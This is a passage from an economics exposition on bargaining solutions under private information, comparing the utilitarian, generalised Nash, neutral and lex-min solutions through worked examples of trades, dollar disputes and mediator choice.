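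Nehring's argument relies heavily on the premise that the players accept the sum as their standard under full information. De Clippel (2010), in *Comment on "The Veil of Public Ignorance"*, applies the same method to standards that favour equality, meaning that shifting utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one counts as a strict improvement. Suppose that both players now think the coin is fair. Beforehand, each is indifferent between betting and not betting, so the Pareto axiom ranks the two as equal. But once the coin has landed, one player is a dollar up and the other a dollar down, which is worse than no bet by an egalitarian standard. The axioms therefore conflict even though the players have a common prior. De Clippel shows that the same conflict arises in any problem where at least two players have two or more types each and the prior has full support.

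The utilitarian sum avoids the conflict because it does not depend on how utility is divided in each case. Players who accept this when they know everything have good reason to accept it for types too. But someone who cares about inequality between the two players would reject state independence, so Nehring's theorem gives them no reason to adopt the utilitarian solution.

### What strong types give up

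Myerson compares the utilitarian mechanism with two others from the same family. A lower y gives a strong trader a better price when trading with a weak one, and q is as high as it can be without giving traders a reason to lie.

| Weak trader's profit y | Chance q of a sale between a weak and a strong trader | Strong type expects | Weak type expects | Both traders' total before types are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
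| 20 | 5/6 | 0 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| 10 | 5/8 | 3.125 | 28.125 | 31.25 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 5 | 25 | 30 |

All three mechanisms are interim incentive efficient, so no feasible mechanism is better for every type than any of them. They differ in which types they favour. At y = 20, a strong seller gets exactly the 80 dollars the object is worth to him. At y = 0, he gets 100 dollars from a weak buyer and takes the whole gain.

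Better prices for strong traders give weak ones more reason to imitate them, so q has to fall. At y = 0, half of the sales between a weak and a strong trader fail, and the traders miss a worthwhile sale a quarter of the time overall, compared with one time in twelve at y = 20. Because of these lost sales, moving from y = 20 to y = 0 costs a weak trader 8.33 dollars but gives a strong one only 5.

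The exchange rate is the same throughout the family. Each dollar for a strong type costs a weak type 1.67 dollars, and in every row of the table

3 · (weak type's profit) + 5 · (strong type's profit) = 100.

The types are equally likely, so the utilitarian sum weights them equally and is highest at y = 20. A mediator would choose y = 0 only if a dollar for the strong type counted for more than 1.67 dollars for the weak type. Because the trade-off is linear, no weighting makes a compromise such as y = 10 better than both extremes, and one type gets its best mechanism in the family while the other gets its worst.

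### Why the winning type cannot compensate the losing one

Economists' common defence of a policy with winners and losers, that the larger total would let the winners compensate the losers, isn't available between the types of one player. De Clippel, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2010), in *Egalitarian Equivalence under Asymmetric Information*, contrast the bilateral sale with the theory of optimal taxation, which James Mirrlees founded in 1971. A tax authority doesn't know how productive any particular person is, but in a large population all types of people exist. When the authority maximises the sum of utilities, it weighs gains to some actual people against losses to others.

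The sale has only one seller. If he turns out to be strong, he expects to gain nothing from the y = 20 mechanism, and there is no weak seller to receive the 33.33 dollars that were supposed to outweigh this. The utilitarian sum includes those dollars only because the seller might have been weak.

At y = 20, a mediator can't use the buyer to move money from the weak type of seller to the strong type. Suppose the buyer collected a dollar from the seller if he reported being weak and paid him a dollar if he reported being strong, so that she broke even on average. A weak seller already does as well by lying as by telling the truth, so any such payment would lead him to claim to be strong. An outside insurer would face the same problem, since it couldn't observe the seller's type either. The only way to help the strong type is to change the mechanism itself, as lowering y does, and that destroys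 67 cents for every dollar the strong type gains.

### The objection from known types

Holmstrom and Myerson argued in 1983 that the solution is unsatisfactory for players who know their types from the start. In a 1984 passage that van Damme and Lang quote, Myerson argued that because a player already knows his type when bargaining begins, an analyst should not judge a mechanism by the player's average payoff across all the types he might have been.

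A seller who knows that the object is worth 80 dollars to him compares 0, 3.125 and 5. He has no reason to accept zero just because he would have expected 33.33 dollars if the object were worth nothing to him. He could reasonably say that the mediator is asking him to make a sacrifice for somebody who isn't there. A weak seller already prefers y = 20, so he doesn't need the average to persuade him. The ex-ante calculation therefore adds no reason that either type would recognise, and in this family it always favours the weak type.

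There is some evidence that bargaining between informed players leads to a different solution from the ex-ante utilitarian one. In a model by de Clippel and colleagues, the parties know their types when they bargain, and their private information later becomes verifiable. As bargaining frictions vanish, any interim efficient bargaining outcome belongs, under mild conditions, to the neutral solution, which Myerson proposed in place of the utilitarian one.

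The objection concerns the players' own reasons. A mediator doesn't know which types she faces, so for her an average over types is an average over the people who might be in the room. But even she need not use it. *Egalitarianism under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, 2010) considers an uninformed arbitrator who wants everybody to have the same expected benefits, whatever their types turn out to be. Where exact equality is impossible or would be wasteful, the paper's *interim lex-min solution* picks the mechanism that gives the worst-off type the highest expected utility. It breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest expected utility, and so on. Of the three mechanisms in the table, y = 0 ranks first, since its worst-off types expect 5 dollars.

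The lex-min solution protects every type, however unlikely. Even if the probability of a strong seller were one in a million, the arbitrator would give up sales between ordinary traders to improve the strong seller's terms. De Clippel's arbitrator is wrong to treat an improbable type as if it mattered as much as a probable one, and the utilitarian arbitrator makes the opposite mistake of almost ignoring it.

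### The reply for parties who agree early

The objection no longer holds if the parties settle on a mechanism before they learn their types. Each then wants only to maximize its own payoff, averaged over its possible types. Either trader in Myerson's sale expects 16.67 dollars at y = 20, 15.63 at y = 10 and 15 at y = 0, so both prefer y = 20. Neither has to imagine being another person. A seller who later turns out to be strong has no complaint about the terms, because he accepted them when he was just as likely to gain from them.

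Crawford starts from this kind of early agreement. It fits partners who write a contract at the start of a project, before either knows its costs, but it fits less well when the private information is an outside option that a negotiator already has, such as another job offer. Van Damme and Lang assume that the players know their types from the start, so they can't use the reply.

The utilitarian solution averages over types as if the parties had not yet learned their own, but it also requires that each party be willing to take part after learning its type. Parties who could bind themselves early would drop this participation requirement and use the expected-externality mechanism, which gives each of Myerson's traders 17.50 dollars instead of 16.67. The solution as defined is therefore the right choice in a fairly special case, where the parties agree before they know their types but can still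 withdraw afterwards. Employees who may resign and members of a joint venture with an exit clause are in this position.

### The need for a common scale

A mediator must be able to compare utilities to add them up, but expected-utility theory doesn't provide a way to do this. Doubling all of a player's utilities doesn't change any of the player's choices, but it doubles the player's weight in the sum. Nash's solution for public types is unaffected, because doubling one factor of a product doesn't change which outcome maximizes it.

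The difficulty extends to the types of a single player. Before learning its type, a player can say how it would weigh a gain as one type against a gain as another, and this fixes a scale between the types' utilities. Once it knows its type, none of its remaining choices depends on that comparison. If the mediator doubled the strong types' utilities in the sale, the weighted sum would be highest at y = 0 instead of y = 20, although neither trader would behave differently.

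Money is a natural scale for utility when the players are risk-neutral and a dollar matters equally to everyone, as Myerson and Satterthwaite assume. Otherwise, the choice of scale can determine the result. De Clippel proves that in every problem there is exactly one way to rescale the types' utilities so that the utilitarian solution also gives every type the same utility. The conflict between maximizing total utility and equalizing it therefore depends partly on how utility is scaled.

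### When the solution is ex-post efficient

The utilitarian solution is not ex-post efficient in the sale, because no feasible mechanism is. It is ex-post efficient when outside options are private and the frontier is linear, provided that the prior has full support and the mediator chooses a suitable scale.

Van Damme and Lang work out a case in which two players bargain over an indivisible dollar and get ten cents each if they disagree. Each player is risk-averse with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and otherwise risk-neutral. If getting nothing is worth 0 and getting the dollar is worth 1, ten cents are worth 0.1 to a risk-neutral player and 0.4 to a risk-averse one. The players' payoffs add up to 1 if either gets the dollar and to at most 0.8 if they disagree, so the sum is highest exactly when they never disagree. Among symmetric mechanisms, van Damme and Lang arrive at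 a coin toss, which gives every type an expected payoff of 0.5.

Symmetry matters here because all efficient mechanisms have the same sum of utilities. A lottery that gave player 1 the dollar with probability 0.6 would also have a total of 1, and even a risk-averse player 2 would accept it. On a linear frontier, utilitarianism rules out waste but does not determine the division between the players. Like every efficient mechanism in this model, the utilitarian solution does not depend on a player's type.

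Even the efficiency of the utilitarian solution depends on how the players' utilities are scaled. Suppose the mediator counts player 1's utility twice. Every efficient mechanism must give player 2 at least 0.4, because player 2 might be risk-averse, so the weighted sum is at most 2 · 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6. Now let player 1 demand a 0.9 chance of the dollar. A risk-neutral player 2 accepts the remaining 0.1 chance, and a risk-averse one refuses. Player 1 expects 0.823 and player 2 expects 0.13, for a weighted sum of 1.776. The mediator prefers this mechanism, which ends in disagreement one time in ten, whenever player 1's utility counts for more than about 1.21 times player 2's.

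Van Damme and Lang decline to apply the equal-gains standard to their basic model because the players' utility scales can vary independently there. The same reasoning is an objection to adding the players' utilities. Their finding that the utilitarian solution is efficient holds for the scale on which both players value their favourite at 1 and the other's favourite at 0.

### A constructed example with a bent frontier

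If the frontier bends, the solution can be wasteful on that scale too, even though efficient mechanisms exist. In an example constructed to show this, two players have three possible agreements, with payoffs (player 1's first) of (1, 0), (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 1). The frontier joins these points with straight lines. Player 1's outside option is worth 0.2, and both players know this. Player 2's is worth 0.1 with probability 0.99 and 0.55 with probability 0.01, and only player 2 knows which.

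Both players know that they should agree. A lottery that selects the middle agreement with probability 0.9 and player 2's favourite with probability 0.1 is worth 0.81 to player 1 and 0.55 to player 2, so every type accepts it.

An efficient mechanism can't do better than that lottery. Because it must be type-independent, it has to give both types of player 2 the 0.55 that the rare type needs. Player 1 can then get at most 0.81, for a sum of 1.36. Giving player 2 more would lower the sum further, because on this part of the frontier player 1 loses 1.8 for every 1 that player 2 gains.

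Now let player 1 simply offer the middle agreement. The common type of player 2 accepts 0.5, and the rare type walks away with 0.55. Neither wants to imitate the other. The sum is

0.99 · (0.9 + 0.5) + 0.01 · (0.2 + 0.55) = 1.3935.

This is higher than 1.36, even though the players fail to agree one time in a hundred. Including the rare type would raise the total by 0.61 in that one case but lower it by 0.04 in each of the other 99, because the common type would have to get the better terms too. If the frontier were linear, player 1 would lose exactly what player 2 gained from better terms, so nothing would offset the benefit of including everyone.

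Letting the rare type walk away every time wastes more than necessary. The mediator can offer anyone who claims to be that type the 0.81 and 0.55 lottery with probability 8/9 and disagreement with probability 1/9. A common type who made the claim would expect 8/9 · 0.55 + 1/9 · 0.1 = 0.5, the same as from reporting honestly. The sum rises to about 1.3989, the most any feasible mechanism can achieve, so this is the ex-ante utilitarian solution. The rare type gains nothing over disagreement.

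The stronger type need not be this rare for the result to hold, since the solution includes some disagreement as long as that type's probability is below about 37%. But the result depends on how the players' utilities are scaled. If player 2's utility had 1.8 times the weight of player 1's, moving along this stretch of the frontier would leave the weighted sum unchanged, and the efficient lottery would be optimal.

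Renegotiation undoes both of the wasteful mechanisms. Under the simple offer, when player 2 refuses 0.5, player 1 concludes that player 2's outside option is worth 0.55. Disagreement would leave player 1 with 0.2, but the lottery that gives player 1 0.81 is still available. A mediator who proposed something very slightly better for player 2 would win both players' consent. Disagreement then no longer keeps the common type honest, because a common type who foresees the renegotiation will also refuse the first offer to get at least 0.55 instead of 0.5.

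Once every type of player 2 refuses, player 1 learns nothing from a refusal and may be tempted to hold out, like the union in the strike example. If the players still reach an efficient outcome, every type of player 2 must get at least 0.55, and the sum of the players' expected payoffs can't exceed 1.36. Compared with the simple offer, player 1's expected payoff falls from 0.893 to at most 0.81, while player 2's rises from 0.5005 to at least 0.55. In Myerson's sale, by contrast, renegotiation at the midpoint lowered both traders' ex-ante expected payoffs. Before player 2 learns its type, player 1 would therefore like both players to give up the right to renegotiate, but player 2 would agree only in return for something else.

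## Bargaining solutions that compromise between types

The ex-ante utilitarian solution gives unlikely types little protection, and players who already know their types have no reason of their own to accept it. Two other general solutions, an extension of Nash's solution to private information and Myerson's neutral solution, let each type of a player make its own claims. Both tend to give strong types better terms than weak ones. But when only outside options are private, the frontier is linear, and the prior has full support, every ex-post efficient mechanism gives all of a player's types the same expected payoff, so a solution that favours strong types cannot be ex-post efficient.

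### The generalised Nash solution

When types are public, Nash's solution maximises the product of the two players' gains over disagreement. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended this to private information by giving each type its own factor. Their solution maximises

∏ (U₁(μ | t₁) − t₁)^f₁(t₁) · ∏ (U₂(μ | t₂) − t₂)^f₂(t₂),

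where each product runs over one player's types, tᵢ is the type's payoff from disagreement, and the exponent fᵢ(tᵢ) is the type's prior probability. If any type gains nothing, the whole product is zero, so the solution gives every type some gain whenever that is feasible.

Harsanyi and Selten chose the equilibrium of a particular bargaining game that maximised the generalised Nash product. In 1979 Myerson maximised the same product over all incentive-compatible mechanisms, and economists now usually mean this version by "the generalised Nash solution".

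Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sets out the axioms behind the formula. Most of them adapt Nash's own. The solution must be individually rational and Pareto efficient within the feasible set, and it must not depend on the players' utility scales or on the names of players and types. It must also stay the same if the players lose options that they would not have chosen. Two further axioms concern types:

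- *Splitting types.* If one type becomes two identical types that share its probability, each must get what the original type got.
- *Mixing probabilities.* If two priors lead to the same solution for the same feasible set, so must any weighted average of the two priors.

These axioms explain why the exponents are probabilities. If every type had an exponent of 1, splitting a type into two copies would square its factor and double its influence. With probabilities as exponents, splitting a type of probability 0.1 into two of 0.05 leaves the product unchanged. The formula also satisfies the mixing axiom, because the logarithm of the product is a probability-weighted sum. A mechanism that maximises this sum under two priors also maximises it under any average of them.

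### A compromise over an indivisible dollar

Van Damme and Lang compare several solutions in the dollar dispute where each player gets ten cents if they fail to agree. If the full dollar has utility 1, ten cents has utility 0.1 for a risk-neutral player and 0.4 for a risk-averse one. The risk-averse type, which has probability 0.1, is therefore the strong one.

If types were public, Nash's solution would give a strong player a 0.65 chance of winning the dollar against a weak one. When types are private, the generalised Nash solution reduces that chance to 0.54. Two weak players toss a coin, and two players who claim to be strong get no deal.

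The threat of disagreement is just enough to keep weak players honest. A weak player expects 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.46 = 0.496 from reporting honestly and 0.9 · 0.54 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.496 from claiming to be strong. A strong player who reports honestly expects 0.9 · 0.54 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.526.

Weak types get 0.004 less and strong types get 0.026 more than under the utilitarian solution, which is a coin toss in every case. This exchange raises the product because the product depends on proportional changes in each type's gain over disagreement. A weak player's gain falls from 0.4 to 0.396, or by 1%, while a strong player's rises from 0.1 to 0.126, or by 26%. The strong player's proportional change is still larger after weighting by the probabilities of the weak and strong types, 0.9 and 0.1.

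Strong players could get still better terms if some meetings between a strong and a weak player also ended in disagreement. But these meetings are 18 times as common as meetings between two strong players, so allowing disagreement in them would lower the product. The generalised Nash solution therefore wastes gains only when both players are strong, which happens one time in a hundred.

Although this is a small loss, it is enough to make the solution unstable. When two players have both claimed to be strong, each knows that a coin toss is better than disagreement whatever their true types. If they expect to replace the disagreement with a coin toss, a weak player who lies expects

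0.9 · 0.54 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.536,

compared with 0.496 from honesty. Weak players will therefore lie. If they all do, both players always claim to be strong, and the mechanism always prescribes disagreement. As long as the players still settle on the coin toss, every type then expects 0.5.

In this example, renegotiation thus turns the generalised Nash solution into the utilitarian one. It slightly raises both players' ex-ante expected payoffs, from 0.499 to 0.5, whereas renegotiation at the midpoint lowered both traders' ex-ante expected payoffs in Myerson's sale. Only a player who already knows that it is strong would want to rule out renegotiation here.

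### Equality, total utility and the Nash product

De Clippel's interim lex-min solution, which gives priority to the worst-off type, goes further in protecting strong types. He first requires that no type of any player lose when more decisions become available. This conflicts with incentive efficiency, even when players can pay each other. He therefore imposes the requirement only at mechanisms where the incentive constraints still allow utility to move from any type of one player to any type of another. Together with incentive efficiency, equal treatment and two technical conditions, this weaker requirement leads towards the lex-min solution but does not fully determine it.

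In the dollar dispute, the strong type gains less over disagreement than the weak type under every symmetric, interim incentive efficient mechanism. If the arbitrator compares gains, the lex-min solution therefore maximizes the strong type's gain. When a strong player meets a weak one, the strong player gets the dollar with probability 0.44 and they disagree with probability 0.56. Two strong players always disagree. The strong type's expected payoff rises to 0.637 and the weak type's falls to 0.456, but the players disagree about 11% of the time.

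If the arbitrator compared expected payoffs instead of gains, the lex-min solution would be the coin toss, which gives every type 0.5. The solution's efficiency can therefore depend on whether the arbitrator subtracts a strong player's better outside option from that player's payoff.

De Clippel also shows that the mechanisms that maximise the generalised Nash product are the ones that are both utilitarian and egalitarian once the types' utilities are rescaled to reconcile the two standards.

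The dollar dispute shows why. Under the generalised Nash solution, a weak type gains 0.396 and a strong type 0.126. Divide each type's gain by these amounts, so that each now gains exactly 1. A mediator who maximises the probability-weighted sum of the rescaled gains then gives each unit of a type's original utility a weight equal to

the type's probability ÷ its gain.

These are the rates at which the logarithm of the Nash product rises with each type's gain. A small change that increased the rescaled sum would therefore also increase the product, which is impossible at the product's maximum. Because the set of feasible payoffs is convex, no larger change can increase the sum either.

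This gives the generalised Nash solution a second justification, but the rescaling does not make disagreement less wasteful. Two strong players would still prefer a coin toss to their outcome under this joint standard.

### Probabilities that no choice can reveal

The neutral solution starts from a *probability-invariance* axiom, which the generalised Nash solution violates. Under this axiom, a bargaining solution should treat two descriptions of a problem the same way if they lead to the same choices. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each case by the utility of the outcome in that case, so halving the probability and doubling the utility changes neither the product nor any choice.

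Suppose that player 1 is strong with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, and that player 2 cares one fifth as much about the outcome when player 1 is strong and 1.8 times as much when player 1 is weak. Since 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 · 1.8 = 0.9, player 2 expects the same utility from every mechanism as before. Player 1's expectations do not change either, because they depend on the probabilities of player 2's types, which are the same as before. The incentive constraints are also the same, so neither player's behavior could show which description was correct.

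The exponent on player 1's strong type rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the generalised Nash solution shifts in that type's favour and violates the axiom. The ex-ante utilitarian solution also violates it, because it weights the types by the same probabilities.

Probability invariance suits players who know their types from the start. A player who knows that it is strong no longer needs the probability of being strong, which now matters only to the other player. But if the players choose a mechanism before learning their types, each cares how likely it is to be strong, so the axiom has less appeal.

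### Random dictatorship

Besides probability invariance, Myerson uses a *random-dictatorship* axiom and an *extension* axiom. The neutral solutions form the smallest set that satisfies all three.

Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* introduces random dictatorship with a sale in which both values are public. The object is worth nothing to the seller and $10 to the buyer. A seller who could dictate the terms would charge $10, and a buyer who could do so would pay nothing. If a coin toss decides who dictates, each expects to gain $5, the same as from a sale at $5. The random-dictatorship axiom makes such a lottery a solution whenever it is clear what each dictator would demand and the lottery is interim incentive efficient.

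Private information makes it harder to say what a dictator would demand. In another of Salamanca's examples, an object is high-quality with probability 2/5 and low-quality otherwise, and only the seller knows which. A high-quality object is worth 5 dollars to the seller and 10 to the buyer, and a low-quality one is worth nothing to the seller and 5 to the buyer. The buyer would pay up to 7 dollars for an object of unknown quality. At that price, a seller with a high-quality object gains 2 dollars and one with a low-quality object gains 7.

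The seller could instead promise to charge 5 dollars for a low-quality object, and to charge 10 dollars for a high-quality object but sell it only half of the time. A seller with a high-quality object then gains 2.50 dollars on average and one with a low-quality object gains 5 dollars, so the two types prefer different plans. But if only a seller with a low-quality object demanded 7 dollars, the buyer would infer the quality and refuse to pay more than 5 dollars.

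Salamanca argues that both types should demand the second plan. It is *safe*, meaning that the buyer would accept it and the seller would report honestly, whatever the buyer inferred from the demand. It is also *undominated*, because no incentive-compatible plan that the buyer would accept makes one type of seller better off without hurting the other. Myerson calls a plan with both properties a *strong solution*. Not every problem has one, and a strong solution need not be ex-post efficient. Here, half of the high-quality objects remain unsold, although both parties know a sale would be worth 5 dollars.

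In the dollar dispute, a dictator of either type demands a 0.9 chance of the dollar. A weak responder accepts the remaining 0.1, and a strong one refuses. A weak dictator expects 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82 and a strong dictator 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.85. The responder gets only the value of its outside option. If each player has an even chance of dictating, the types expect

weak: ½ · 0.82 + ½ · 0.10 = 0.46

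strong: ½ · 0.85 + ½ · 0.40 = 0.625.

Van Damme and Lang print 0.415 for the weak type, but the average of their own figures is 0.46.

The players now disagree one time in ten. Two strong players never agree, and a strong and a weak player fail to agree whenever the weak one dictates.

Renegotiation undoes this compromise too. The dictator learns from a refusal that the responder is strong, and both would then prefer an efficient lottery that gives the responder at least 0.4. Since a weak responder gets only 0.1 by accepting, it will also refuse if it expects such a lottery. Even if the dictator kept all the bargaining power after a refusal, an efficient settlement would give the dictator 0.6 and the responder 0.4. Every type would then expect 0.5 before the coin toss that decides who dictates.

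### Virtual utility

A lottery between two dictators can be inefficient, and the extension axiom deals with such cases. Salamanca illustrates it by taking the sale with public values and adding a 60% tax on the seller's income above 5 dollars. A seller who dictates charges 10 dollars but keeps only 7, so random dictatorship gives the seller 3.50 dollars on average and the buyer 5. Even with the tax, a sale at 5 dollars would give each of them 5 dollars, which is better for the seller and equally good for the buyer. Random dictatorship would give the same payoffs without the tax, so by the extension axiom they are also the solution of the taxed problem.

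When information is private, new options can change the incentives for honesty, so an analyst cannot simply add whatever options would make dictatorship efficient. Myerson instead changes the utilities in which the players compare outcomes. If type r is tempted to imitate type t, the *virtual utility* of type t exaggerates the difference between them. For outcome a, it equals

vᵢ(a, t) = [(λ(t) + Σ α(r | t)) · uᵢ(a, t) − Σ α(t | r) · uᵢ(a, r)] / fᵢ(t),

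with both sums over the player's other types r. Here λ(t) is the weight that the solution gives to type t. The multiplier α(r | t) is the rate at which the weighted total would start to rise if the mechanism could let type t gain slightly by claiming to be type r.

In the dollar dispute, only weak types are tempted to lie. Van Damme and Lang find that the random-dictatorship mechanism is interim efficient for a weight of 11/15 on a weak type, which leaves 4/15 for a strong type. The multiplier on the weak type's temptation works out at 1/6. A weak player's virtual utility is then the same as its actual utility. A strong player's is

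8/3 of its own utility − 5/3 of what a weak player would get from the same outcome.

In virtual terms, the dollar is still worth 8/3 − 5/3 = 1 to a strong player, but disagreement is now worth 8/3 · 0.4 − 5/3 · 0.1 = 0.9, almost as much as the dollar, although its actual value is only 0.4.

A mediator who maximised total virtual utility could treat the types as public. The mediator would have two weak players agree, because the dollar gives them a total of 1 and disagreement only 0.2, and would have two strong players disagree, because disagreement gives them 1.8. For a strong and a weak player, either outcome gives a total of 1. Random dictatorship maximises the total in every case, and since each weak player is indifferent between honesty and lying, no incentive-compatible mechanism achieves a higher weighted total.

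The mechanism also divides the virtual gains equally. These gains arise only when two weak players meet, and they total 0.8, or 0.4 each. A weak player meets another weak player with probability 0.9, so it expects to gain 0.36, for a payoff of 0.46. A strong player should make no virtual gain, so 8/3 of its actual gain must equal 5/3 of 0.36. That makes its actual gain 0.225 and its payoff 0.625. These are the random-dictatorship payoffs, so the mechanism meets Myerson's description of a neutral solution as both efficient and equitable in virtual utility.

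The strong type has a probability of only 1/10 but a weight of 4/15. Myerson calls this property of the neutral solution the "arrogance of strength", because an unlikely strong type can do almost as well as if everyone had to bargain on its terms.

The four solutions agree that two weak players should toss a coin, but they differ in the other cases:

| Solution | Strong player against a weak one | Two strong players | Weak type expects | Strong type expects | Overall chance of disagreement |
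|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante utilitarian | Coin toss | Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Generalised Nash | Strong player wins with probability 0.54, weak player with 0.46 | Disagreement | 0.496 | 0.526 | 1% |
| Neutral | Strong player wins with probability 0.45, weak player with 0.05, otherwise disagreement | Disagreement | 0.46 | 0.625 | 10% |
| Interim lex-min, comparing gains | Strong player wins with probability 0.44, otherwise disagreement | Disagreement | 0.456 | 0.637 | 11% |

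Only the utilitarian solution is ex-post efficient here. Each of the other three gives strong types more by making disagreement more likely.

The neutral solution is sometimes ex-post efficient. De Clippel and colleagues study contingent contracts that face no incentive constraints, so a neutral outcome that is interim efficient is also ex-post efficient in that setting.

### A buyer, a seller and a broker

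Salamanca extends random dictatorship to any number of players, and for two players his solution is the same as Myerson's. In his main example, which he takes from de Clippel, a seller owns an object that is worth nothing to him. With probability 4/5 the buyer is weak and values the object at 90 dollars; otherwise the buyer is strong and values it at 30 dollars. Every type therefore knows a sale is worthwhile, and any fixed price up to 30 dollars would be efficient.

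If the buyer dictates the terms, he pays nothing. If the seller does, he charges 90 dollars and loses the strong buyer, because that price earns him 72 dollars on average and a price of 30 would earn him only 30. Random dictatorship therefore gives a weak buyer 45 dollars on average, a strong buyer 15 and the seller 36. This is interim incentive efficient, but the total expected gain is 75 dollars out of a possible 78, because strong buyers don't buy when the seller dictates.

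If the seller can make a new offer after a refusal, he will want to lower his price to 30 dollars, since he then knows the buyer is strong. A weak buyer who expects this will refuse to pay 90. Suppose the seller therefore charges 30 dollars whenever he dictates. His expected gain falls from 36 dollars to 15, a weak buyer's rises from 45 to 75, and a strong buyer's stays at 15. The total expected gain is now the full 78 dollars. As in the Coase conjecture, renegotiation hurts the seller because he cannot maintain his high price.

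If a broker who can verify the buyer's value joins the buyer and seller, the seller can charge each type a different price without relying on the buyer's word, and all worthwhile sales can go ahead. Suppose each of the three players has an equal chance of dictating the terms. When the broker dictates, he can demand only the 3 dollars that verification adds, because the buyer and seller could otherwise return to their own agreement. The broker therefore expects 1 dollar and the seller 38, while the two types of buyer still expect 45 and 15.

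This outcome is ex-post efficient, and the seller bears the whole expected cost of the broker. Salamanca considers this fair because only the seller needs the broker's help to extract the full surplus. An earlier solution by Myerson for more than two players gives the broker nothing, even though some gains from trade would be lost without him.

### Choosing a mediator without appearing weak

The axioms describe a fair compromise, but they do not show that informed players would choose one. Kim (2017), in *Interim third-party selection in bargaining*, studies disputes in which the parties must agree on a mediator. For a class of these disputes, Kim finds that the parties choose the mediator that is best for strong types and worst for weak ones, because neither party wants to appear weak.

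In *Endogenous Choice of a Mediator*, Kim (2014) models two countries that can go to war or make peace. Either can start a war alone. Suppose war is worth zero to each country, and each is strong with probability 0.4 and weak otherwise. Peace is worth 4 to each country if both are weak and 2 to each if both are strong. If only one is strong, peace is worth −1 to the strong country and 4 to the weak one.

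A mediator who always recommends peace gives a strong country an expected payoff of 0.4 · 2 − 0.6 · 1 = 0.2 and a weak one 4. Both types would accept this rather than go to war. A second mediator recommends peace between countries of equal strength and war between unequal ones. A strong country then expects 0.8 and a weak one 2.4. Before learning its type, each country expects 2.48 under the first mediator and 1.76 under the second, who recommends war 48% of the time.

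Kim shows that the neutral solution nevertheless selects the harsher mediator. If the countries have provisionally chosen the peacemaker and then vote publicly on whether to switch, strong countries vote for the harsher mediator. A country that votes against the switch appears weak, and a strong opponent that believes this will prefer war to the peacemaker's terms. Weak countries therefore also have reason to vote for the switch. In Kim's model, only the harsher mediator survives such a vote against every alternative.

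According to Kim, every interim incentive efficient mediator in this model is durable, because Holmstrom and Myerson's test assumes that the players learn nothing from a failed vote. Durability therefore does not single out this mediator, and the result that does depends on the votes being public and on how each country interprets the other's opposition.

The harsher mediator is ex-post efficient in this example, despite being the worst of the interim efficient mediators ex ante. A strong country prefers war with a weak one to peace, so no available outcome would be better for both. But this holds only because the terms of peace are fixed. If the weak country could transfer 2 of the 4 it gains from peace to the strong one, peace would be worth 1 to the strong country and 2 to the weak one, so both would want to renegotiate the war.

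When countries are more likely to be strong, the solution can fail the ex-post test even with fixed terms. If each country is strong with probability 0.55, a weak country would claim to be strong to make peace with strong opponents. To prevent this, the harsher mediator must also start a war between two strong countries with probability 2/11, even though it is clear from their reports that both would prefer peace.

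Strategic reasoning alone does not force the countries to choose this mediator. *A Noncooperative Foundation of the Neutral Bargaining Solution* (Kim, 2020) examines a game in which informed players select a mechanism, for a class of problems with a unique neutral solution. Every interim incentive efficient mechanism can be an equilibrium outcome, and the standard ways of ruling out implausible equilibria do not narrow the choice. Fear of appearing weak can lead players to the neutral solution, but other beliefs about what a proposal reveals can support a mechanism that is better for weak types.
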